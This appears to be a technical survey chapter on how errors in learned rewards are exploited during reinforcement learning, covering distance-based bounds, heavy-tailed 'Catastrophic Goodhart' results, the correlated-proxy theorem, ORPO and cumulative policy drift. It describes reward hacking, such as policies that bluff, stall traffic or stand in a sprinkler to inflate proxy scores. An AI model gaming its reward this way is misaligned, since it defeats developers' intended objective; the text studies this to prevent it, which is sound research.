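A reward error can help when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Policy gradient on the true reward then first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, and learning almost stops there. In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the true rewards were 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Replacing the 0.8 with −1 let the policy go directly to the best response. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If its initial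 probability is $p$, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$, while training on the altered reward takes at most another constant times $p^{-1}$. The ratio of these bounds grows only tenfold when $p$ falls by a factor of $10^{13}$.

This kind of benefit can come with an initial drop in the true return. Suppose the best, mediocre and bad responses have probabilities of 0.01, 0.92 and 0.07, with the rewards from that experiment, so the true return is 0.676. Under the altered reward, the mediocre and bad responses have the same slightly negative advantage, but the gradient lowers the mediocre response's logit faster because that response is more common. Some of the probability it loses goes to the bad response, so the true return falls at first. A guarantee that the true return never drops would rule out this faster route.

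Because the policy can be drawn to mediocre responses, some reward errors are also harmful without any reward hacking. If the learned reward gives a common, poor response a middling score, the policy can stall there even though the best response still scores highest. Shang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to satisfy two constraints in each response. They compared a partial-credit reward, which gave 0.5 for each constraint met, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave 1 only when both were met. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to meet either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit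 succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Shang and colleagues then tested whether the classification helps choose a reward model. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response highest. Their variant does not count a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the gold reward. The variant typically predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable responses, as the theory about rare responses suggests, did not consistently help.

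## How far accuracy near the initial policy carries

Ranking accuracy, like any other test on held-out comparisons, is an average over responses that the initial policy tends to produce. To find out what a good average implies for a later policy, we can write it as a limit on the reward error. Let $d_0$ be the occupancy measure of the initial policy $\pi_0$, and $d_\pi$ that of a later policy $\pi$. A learned reward is accurate near the initial policy if

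$$\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[|e(s,a)|\big] \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. The true return of the later policy depends on the error's average under $d_\pi$ instead. In this section, $J_R(\pi)$ stands for the average reward $\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[R]$, which is the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

### The largest probability ratio

Suppose the later policy visits no state-action pair more than $B$ times as often as the initial policy does. Then

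$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{d_0}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_0}\,|e|\right] \le B\,\epsilon.$$

The average error can grow by exactly a factor of $B$. In the example with three responses, a policy that always bluffs has $B = 1{,}000$, and its average error is 0.8, compared with 0.0008 for the initial policy.

For long responses, $B$ grows very quickly. If judges check 10,000 responses from the initial policy and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that this policy triggers a mistake in fewer than about 0.03% of its responses. If training then makes every token of some 300-token response 3% more probable, the whole response becomes about 7,000 times as probable. Since 7,000 times 0.03% is more than 100%, the check puts no limit on how often the new policy triggers a mistake.

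A similar constant appears when the learned object is a simulator of the environment. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) bound the gap between a policy's real and simulated value by a local error multiplied by a coverage constant. They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Finding the policy that exploits the simulator most is a reinforcement learning problem with the one-step error as the reward. Likewise, the policy whose score a learned reward inflates most is the one that maximizes the return of $e$.

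### Low error, high regret

Regret is the best achievable true return minus the true return a policy earns. A learned reward can have an arbitrarily small average error under the initial policy and still lead to the largest possible regret. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the initial policy gives probability $p$ to a response whose true reward is 0. If a learned reward scores this response just above all the others but is correct everywhere else, its average error is at most about $p$. The policy that maximizes this learned reward always produces that response. In the three-response example, always bluffing has a regret of $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, and no policy has more.

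A low enough average error $\epsilon$ limits regret if the initial policy gives every state-action pair a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. No single error can then exceed $\epsilon/p_{\min}$, so the regret is at most $2\epsilon/p_{\min}$. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{1410}$ different 300-token responses, so the least probable one has a probability of at most about $10^{-1410}$. The average error would have to be even smaller than that for the bound to be informative.

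### Chi-squared divergence

The ratio bound depends on the single worst pair. A bound based on the chi-squared divergence averages over all pairs:

$$\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(d_\pi-d_0)^2}{d_0} = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_0}\right] - 1.$$

Let $\bar e$ be the average error under $d_0$. Subtracting a constant from the error changes no difference between policies, so

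$$J_e(\pi) - J_e(\pi_0) = \sum_{s,a}\Big[\sqrt{d_0}\,(e-\bar e)\Big]\left[\frac{d_\pi-d_0}{\sqrt{d_0}}\right] \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{d_0}(e)\;\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products using the sizes of the two lists of numbers being multiplied. The first factor under the root is the variance of the error, which comes from the validation data, and the second measures how far the policy has moved.

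After 12 exponential updates in the three-response example, the chi-squared divergence is 5.2 and the standard deviation of the error under the initial policy is 0.025. The bound limits the inflation of the learned return to 0.058, and the actual inflation is 0.045. The learned return rose by 0.106, so the true return must have risen by at least 0.048.

### KL divergence and thin tails

Language model developers usually measure KL divergence, and it too gives a bound if large errors are rare enough. For any number $\lambda > 0$, consider the distribution proportional to $d_0\,e^{\lambda(e-\bar e)}$, where the first $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and the one in the exponent is the reward error. The KL divergence from $d_\pi$ to this distribution cannot be negative. Writing that out and rearranging gives

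$$J_e(\pi) - J_e(\pi_0) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[\exp(\lambda(e-\bar e))\big]\Big).$$

Now suppose the error has tails no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, so that the logarithm is at most $\lambda^2s^2/2$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

$$J_e(\pi) - J_e(\pi_0) \le s\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)}.$$

The KL bound is much tighter than the chi-squared bound when the policy has moved a long way. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{KL}}-1$, so it is at least 22,000 when the KL divergence is 10 nats. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL bound limits the inflation to 0.45, but the chi-squared bound allows 14.8 or more.

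The comparison can reverse for a rare, large mistake. The policy after 12 updates is 0.77 nats from the initial policy, and some policy at that distance would bluff 18% of the time, with an inflation of 0.14. The chi-squared divergence limits bluffing more strictly because a response's contribution to it grows with the probability ratio, whereas the contribution to KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. For a response that has become 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9.

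### Heavy-tailed errors

If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the logarithm in the KL bound is infinite for every $\lambda$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no other argument can give a finite bound. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, they construct another distribution that is arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence and has an arbitrarily large mean.

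The construction raises the probability that the error exceeds a high threshold $t$, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of $t$. Suppose that under the initial policy the error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, so the average error is 1.5 and the variance is only 0.75. Under the new policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-0.8}$.

| Threshold $t$ | Old probability of exceeding $t$ | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Rise in average error |
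|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 2.5% | 0.23 | 630 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.063% | 0.012 | 400,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.0016% | 0.0005 | 250 million | 23.8 |

In each successive row of the table, the policy deviates less often but each deviation has a greater effect, and the KL divergence falls towards zero. The chi-squared divergence rises, so the bound based on it still holds, though it would fail if the errors had infinite variance.

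Kwa and colleagues show that this construction is possible with a language model. They multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its score, then derive the next-token probabilities that give these new response probabilities. If errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed and the true reward is not heavy-tailed, some policies have a huge learned return and almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, but a true return no better than the initial policy's. A reference penalty does not rule out these policies, whatever its coefficient.

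The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Bounding the reward has a drawback when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. For example, it gives a trading program no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the bounds.

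They also tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model, as were the smaller model's on 30,000 random token sequences. The result for the larger model on random sequences was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but a policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This is evidence against extreme tails in those models, but samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-million responses, and the tests measured the models' scores rather than their errors.

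Thin-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe. In another theorem, the true return grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are both thin-tailed and independent of the true reward. The paper gives an example where independence is replaced by the weaker condition that the error averages zero at every value of the true reward, and the result fails. The true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher learned rewards then mostly selects large errors, and the true reward stops rising. Its limit is 1 (the paper prints 0), because the selection favours the top of the interval. Real reward models probably violate independence, since whatever makes a response score too high can also make it worse.

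### Similar actions, different states

All the bounds so far compare occupancy measures. Developers usually limit the difference between action probabilities instead, and over many steps a small difference there can add up to a large difference in occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only the difference in action probabilities cannot guarantee that true reward won't fall. Their result covers KL and a large family of similar divergences, and it holds for any penalty that increases with the divergence and is fixed in advance.

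Their counterexample has two states that the agent can never leave, where the learned and true rewards agree. From a third state, the agent can exit to a fourth, which it can never leave either. The true reward is 1 in the third state and −1 in the fourth, and the learned reward swaps these values. At each step in the third state, the initial policy exits with probability $1-\gamma$, and the new policy exits with probability $2(1-\gamma)$.

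With $\gamma = 0.99$, the chance of leaving at each step rises from 1% to 2%. If the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.5 under the initial policy, the share of time in the fourth state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The average learned reward rises by 0.083 and the average true reward falls by the same amount, while the average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.0003 nats. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the divergence shrinks to zero but the loss of true reward stays about the same.

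The same effect appeared in a simulator of diabetes treatment. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the initial policy had similar action probabilities, but it let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

This problem does not arise for a language model writing a single response. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each text, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the accumulated divergence between next-token distributions. They expected the two to differ once models are trained on multi-turn conversations or with tools, where replies from a user or a program also help determine what comes next.

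### The correlated-proxy theorem

The chi-squared bound treats every difference between the learned and true rewards as an error, including a harmless difference in scale. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by using correlation. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under $d_0$, and define the standardized rewards

$$Z = \frac{R - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{\hat R - J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}.$$

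The learned reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if $\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[\hat Z Z] = r$ for some $r > 0$. Good average accuracy is enough, because if the mean squared error under $d_0$ is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$.

Their theorem covers every policy $\pi$ that avoids the state-action pairs $\pi_0$ never visits:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)}\right).$$

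The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to $\hat Z - rZ$, the part of the learned reward that the true reward does not explain. Under $d_0$ this remainder has mean zero and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot r = 1-r^2$. Its average under $d_\pi$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\hat Z] - r\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[Z] \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)},$$

and solving for $\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[Z]$ gives the theorem. If the learned reward is exactly twice the true one, $r$ is 1 and the penalty vanishes.

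The correlation in the three-response example is 0.914. Applying the theorem to the policies from the exponential updates gives these figures.

| Updates | Chi-squared divergence | Learned gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 0.106 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| 15 | 17.8 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 18 | 55 | 0.195 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
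| 20 | 105 | 0.225 | −0.032 | −0.031 |
| 30 | 638 | 0.339 | −0.313 | −0.300 |

The guarantee stays close to the true change in return throughout, and it turns negative at the 19th update, just when the true return falls below its starting value. It is this close because the learned reward has a single error and the policy moves towards it.

However, computing the guarantee requires $r$, and the validation data may give a misleading estimate of it because the learned and true rewards differ only on rare bluffs. A sample of 1,000 responses from the initial policy has a 37% chance of containing no bluffs. In such a sample the two rewards agree perfectly, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty disappears.

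Even with the right $r$, there may be no policy with a positive guarantee. The factor $1/r$ makes it look as if a weaker correlation helped, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right side can be at most

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)}.$$

The fraction is 0.63 at $r = 0.9$, 0.27 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.05 at $r = 0.1$. For every correlation below 1, there is also a problem where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. These problems contain states where the two rewards disagree but the policy has no real choice, so the disagreement lowers the correlation without creating anything to exploit.

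For language models, the learned reward has an arbitrary zero point on each prompt, which can lower the correlation in the same harmless way. For each prompt, subtracting each reward's average under the initial policy removes this disagreement, and the theorem still applies.

### A guarantee relative to the starting point

The theorem compares $\pi$ with $\pi_0$, whereas monotonic improvement compares each policy with the one before it, so a policy can be guaranteed to beat $\pi_0$ and still be worse than the previous policy. In the table, the guarantee is positive after both 12 and 15 updates, so both policies are certain to be better than the initial one, but the true return falls from 0.580 to 0.572 between them.

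Restarting the theorem from the current policy at each update doesn't work either, because it requires a positive correlation under the current policy, and in this example the correlation is not positive from the 13th update on. Someone with only a validation set from $\pi_0$ would not notice this.

Taking smaller steps does not change the sign of the bound here either. If a system follows a candidate policy in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and the initial policy in the rest, both terms of the bound are proportional to $\alpha$, so the sign depends only on the candidate.

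### Results in five environments

The theorem suggests maximizing

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The gain minus the penalty is zero for the initial policy, so maximizing this difference exactly can never produce a policy with a lower true return than the initial one. The divergence between occupancy measures has no convenient formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the states and actions of the current policy from those of the initial policy. Its output estimates the logarithm of $d_\pi/d_0$. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on this ratio from the learned reward and then trains the policy with PPO.

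The experiments used proxies that correlate with the true reward under the initial policy but can be exploited. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward penalizes commuting time. An unrestrained policy learned to stop a car on the slip road forever, so that motorway traffic never had to let anyone in. The proxy for glucose control prioritizes the cost of insulin, and the one for pandemic policy omits political consequences. In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. For the language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the gold reward is one with 8 billion.

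The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
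| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the initial one, even though the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start. A KL penalty on action probabilities worked well for traffic, but it gave almost no improvement over the initial policy for the pandemic and none for glucose control. The occupancy penalty improved on the initial policy in every environment, though in the pandemic simulator it achieved only a small part of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

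For the language model, where the two kinds of distance are the same, using chi-squared rather than KL divergence made a modest difference. With a separate model as judge, the chi-squared policy had a median win rate of 52.8% against the initial policy, compared with 51.5% for the KL policy. The KL runs were less reliable, and one of the five fell to a win rate of 12%.

The table shows each method's results at the coefficient with the highest true reward, which a developer who has only the learned reward could not identify. In the traffic, glucose and grid world tests, the best coefficient for the occupancy penalty was 0.2 times $\sigma_{\hat R}$. The theorem gives that value for a correlation of 0.98, and a weaker correlation would require a larger coefficient.

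Larger coefficients did not always keep the policy from becoming worse than the initial one. With $\lambda = \sigma_{\hat R}$, which is large enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold at any positive correlation, the median in the glucose simulator was −113 thousand, well below the initial policy's −73 thousand. Exact maximization of the discounted objective could not have produced this result. The guarantee does not apply to the practical algorithm because it estimates the divergence and optimizes a neural network, much as the guarantee for idealized TRPO does not apply to TRPO in practice.

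### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

ORPO still maximizes one particular learned reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the initial policy, and look for the policy with the best return under the worst of these rewards. For a fixed policy, they can solve for the worst reward exactly. It is low on state-action pairs that the policy visits much more often than the initial policy did, unless a high proxy reward accounts for the increase. The correlation does not restrict the reward on pairs that the initial policy never visits, so the reward there can be arbitrarily low.

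The solution gives a new lower bound:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge r\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\hat Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi\,\|\,d_0) - \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\hat Z]^2}.$$

The term subtracted under the root is the part of the policy's movement that the learned reward explains. Moving towards high learned reward necessarily changes the occupancy measure, and the penalty in the earlier theorem includes that part as well. The new bound is the exact minimum over all correlated rewards, so no bound that uses only the learned reward and the correlation can be higher. In the three-response example, it equals the true gain in every row of the table. With three responses, the correlation allows only one pattern of disagreement between the learned and true rewards, and the bluff is an instance of it.

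Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. A second version of their method handles rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and waiting time. The worst reward is then a short list of weights that shows a reader where the policy is vulnerable. Both versions take $r$ as an input. If the chosen value is higher than the real correlation, the true reward lies outside the set and the bound may not hold.

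Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every method that keeps the policy near its starting point suppresses useful improvement and hides the question of what the objective should be. The bounds in this section support the first claim. A distance penalty penalizes a good response that the initial policy rarely gives as much as an equally rare bluff, and it does not correct the score of either.

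Their alternative objective assumes that, for each prompt, the absolute errors of the learned scores add up to at most $\delta$. It selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret relative to the best policy under the same possible reward. The worst-case reward adds all of $\delta$ to the one response with the largest $\hat R(y) - \delta\,\pi(y)$, a high-scoring response that the policy seldom gives. The solution therefore spreads probability over several high-scoring responses. It approaches the greedy policy as $\delta$ shrinks and the uniform policy as $\delta$ grows.

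In the language model benchmark, the best version of the regret-minimizing method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A standard robust method, which maximizes the worst-case return, reached 0.79. These are peaks during training, so reaching them in practice would require knowing when to stop.

Low worst-case regret does not imply improvement over the initial policy. In the three-response example with $\delta = 1$, which is enough to cover the real error of 0.8, the exact solution bluffs 53% of the time, gives the good answer 33% of the time, and gives the adequate answer 13% of the time. Its true return is 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the initial policy. Under this budget, all three scores count as equally uncertain, although the validation data contain hundreds of adequate answers and perhaps one bluff. Wang and colleagues' practical algorithm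 starts from a trained model instead of solving for the optimum directly, but it still sets the budget using KL divergence as a measure of drift.

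## How small updates add up to a large distance

The distance-based bounds in the last section all weaken as the policy moves away from $\pi_0$. Conservative policy iteration and TRPO instead limit the distance between each policy and the next, and each update starts from the policy the previous one produced.

### Adding the distances

For total variation, the triangle inequality limits the sum in every state:

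$$D_{TV}(\pi_k,\pi_0) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{TV}(\pi_i,\pi_{i-1}).$$

If each update stays within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between consecutive policies to 0.071. The sum of these limits passes 1, the largest possible total variation distance, at the 15th update, and from then on it doesn't constrain cumulative drift.

A policy can move almost that fast. In a state with two actions, updates of 0.01 nats can raise the probability of one action from 1% to 99% in about 20 steps. Smaller updates can make the same change in more steps. It takes about 540 with updates of 0.000013 nats, the upper limit for a guaranteed gain in the earlier TRPO example with $\gamma = 0.99$.

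KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the total can exceed the sum of the parts. For three successive policies, the definition rearranges to

$$D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_0) = D_{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_1) + D_{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0) + \sum_a\big(\pi_2(a)-\pi_1(a)\big)\ln\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The last term is positive when the second update adds probability to actions that the first update had already made more likely, and negative when the second update undoes the first.

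Suppose a robot controller draws a motor torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training changes only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means, so shifting the mean by 0.141 gives a divergence of 0.01 nats. Two such shifts in the same direction give a divergence of 0.04 nats from the original policy, twice the sum of the separate divergences. In general, $k$ updates of $\delta$ nats each give a total divergence of $k^2\delta$ nats if they all go in the same direction, or $k\delta$ nats on average if their directions are random.

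With several motors, the updates can also be partly consistent in direction. If a fraction $c$ of each update's length always points the same way and the rest is random, the expected divergence after $k$ updates is $\delta\,(k^2c^2 + k(1-c^2))$.

| Updates of 0.01 nats | All in one direction | Random directions, average | Consistent part $c = 0.2$, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 nat | 0.1 nats | 0.14 nats |
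| 100 | 100 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats |
| 1,000 | 10,000 nats | 10 nats | 410 nats |

Even a weak consistent direction dominates in a long run, because its contribution grows with the square of the number of updates.

In the one-direction case, the square root of the KL divergence adds up exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, assume that it also adds up across successive rounds of language model training, which they call a simplifying assumption. In general, the sum is not an upper limit. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives some response a probability of $10^{-100}$, and one update raises this to 1%. TRPO's divergence puts the old policy first, and the old policy almost never gives this response, so the divergence is only 0.01 nats. With the new policy first, as in the reference penalty, it is 2.2 nats. An algorithm that learns from sampled responses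 would almost certainly never sample this one, but TRPO's constraint allows the update.

### Why the updates line up

If the learned reward rises steadily with torque, its gradient points towards higher torque at every update. TRPO picks the best policy within its limit, so it takes a full step of 0.141 each time, even if the reward rises very slowly. The steps become shorter or change direction only near a peak of the learned reward.

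The exponential update shows the connection with monotonic improvement. If a step size $\eta$ multiplies the reward in its exponent, then after $k$ updates

$$\ln\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = k\eta\,\hat R(y) - \text{constant}.$$

Substituting this into the extra term of the KL formula gives, for the next update,

$$k\eta\,\big[J_{\hat R}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_k)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the update's gain in learned return, which is never negative under a monotonic improvement guarantee. Each update therefore adds at least its own divergence to the policy's divergence from $\pi_0$, and adds more whenever the learned return rises. In the three-response example, the divergences of the first 12 updates sum to 0.05 nats, but the policy ends up 0.77 nats from $\pi_0$.

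Real training estimates gradients from samples, which adds a random part to each step, but the consistent part still seems to dominate. Gao and colleagues trained language models with PPO and no reference penalty, and the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They note that PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent policy, so a well-tuned implementation drifts from the initial policy much more slowly. However, this implicit penalty does not limit the total drift.

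Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO start each step from the policy that the last step produced, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling always starts from the initial policy. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000, so doubling $n$ adds less than 0.7 nats.

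The quadratic growth cannot continue forever when the number of possible responses is finite. If the policy converges to a single response $y$, the divergence levels off at $\ln(1/\pi_0(y))$. For a 300-token response where $\pi_0$ gives each token a probability of 0.1, this limit is about 690 nats.

### The weight left on the initial policy

Conservative policy iteration keeps the initial policy in its mixture, so we can follow its share directly. After $n$ updates with steps $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$, the weight on $\pi_0$ in every state is

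$$w_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\alpha_i).$$

Under Kakade and Langford's stopping rule, the smallest step that the algorithm can take is $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_G/(12R_{\max})$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_G = 0.1$, this is 1/1,200, and the algorithm may make up to 7,200 updates. If it makes all of them at the smallest step,

$$w_{7200} = \left(1-\frac{1}{1200}\right)^{7200} \approx e^{-6} \approx 0.25\%.$$

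Each update replaces less than a thousandth of the policy, but at the end only one decision in 400 still comes from $\pi_0$. The weight on $\pi_0$ falls below one half after about 830 updates.

Larger steps would not reduce the final weight on $\pi_0$ any further, because they have larger guaranteed gains and the total gain cannot exceed $R_{\max}$, so the algorithm has to stop sooner. The step sizes therefore add up to at most $6(1-\gamma)R_{\max}/\varepsilon_G$. This means the stopping rule limits cumulative drift, but very loosely. With $\varepsilon_G = 0.01$, the limit on the sum is 60, and the weight on $\pi_0$ could fall to about $10^{-26}$.

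With $\varepsilon_G = 0.1$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the minimum weight on $\pi_0$ to 55%, but rewards then matter over about 100 decisions instead of 10. For either value of $\gamma$, the chance that $\pi_0$ makes all of these decisions can be as low as $e^{-60}$, or about $10^{-26}$.

These figures are worst cases, because the candidates may choose the same actions as $\pi_0$ in many states. An algorithm that optimizes a faulty learned reward can take just as many steps.

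### Trust regions and reference penalties

The TRPO update depends on the current policy $\pi_i$ but not on $\pi_0$. Two runs that reach the same policy therefore have the same next exact update, even if one started close to that policy and the other took a thousand updates to get there. The reference penalty, in contrast, increases as the policy drifts from the reference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the reference penalty a trust-region penalty, which can obscure the difference between staying near the reference policy and staying near the previous one. Limiting distance from the previous policy does not keep the policy close to the responses on which the reward model was trained.

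In the torque example, suppose the learned reward equals the torque and the reference penalty has a coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$. If $\pi_0$ has a mean of zero, the penalized objective for a policy with mean $\mu$ is $\mu - 0.05\mu^2$, which is highest at $\mu = 10$, 50 nats from $\pi_0$. With only a trust region of 0.01 nats, the mean passes 10 after 71 updates and keeps increasing. If the reference penalty is added, the mean approaches 10 in small steps and stops there.

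The penalized objective also turns monotonic improvement into a limit on drift. Write

$$F(\pi) = J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The divergence is zero at the start, so $F(\pi_0) = J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)$. If $F$ never falls below this value, then $J_{\hat R}(\pi_k) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_0) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)$, and therefore

$$D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_k) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_0)}{\beta}.$$

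With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gains 10 in learned reward can be at most 100 nats away. The best policy in the torque example gains 10 and is 50 nats away. If it also drifted by 10 units in a direction that doesn't affect the reward, it would be 100 nats away, so the bound can hold with equality.

If all learned rewards lie within a range of width $B$, the KL divergence cannot exceed $B/\beta$ at any point in the run. A developer can use this bound to choose $\beta$ before training, then estimate the divergence directly during training, which usually gives a smaller figure. Even when the bound holds, it may be too weak to guarantee much about the true reward. At a divergence of 100 nats, the KL bound for thin-tailed errors allows the learned return to be inflated by 14 standard deviations of the error.

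The bound also assumes that the reference is the starting policy, which is the usual choice according to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint instead. The bound then limits the distance from that checkpoint, and any initial divergence adds to that distance.

### When the penalty in the code differs from the formula

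The TRPO theorem applies only to a fixed reward, but the penalty changes with the policy, so applying the theorem to a penalized reward does not by itself ensure that $F$ never falls. In their PPO runs, Rane and colleagues subtract $\beta\ln(\pi_i/\pi_0)$ from the reward, where $\pi_i$ is the policy that generated the batch, so the reward is fixed during each update. But the new policy's actual penalty is larger than this fixed version by $\beta D_{KL}(\pi_{i+1}\|\pi_i)$, so $F$ rises only if the update gains more than that amount. A small enough step in an improving direction meets this condition, because the gain is proportional to the step size and the extra penalty is proportional to the step size squared.

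Other implementations add the penalty to the training loss, where its exact form matters. In their group-relative runs, Rane and colleagues add the average of $\ln\pi - \ln\pi_0$ over tokens that the model has already sampled. The second logarithm does not depend on the parameters being trained, so its gradient is zero and the term cannot pull the policy towards $\pi_0$ in particular. This may have contributed to the large policy movement in those runs.

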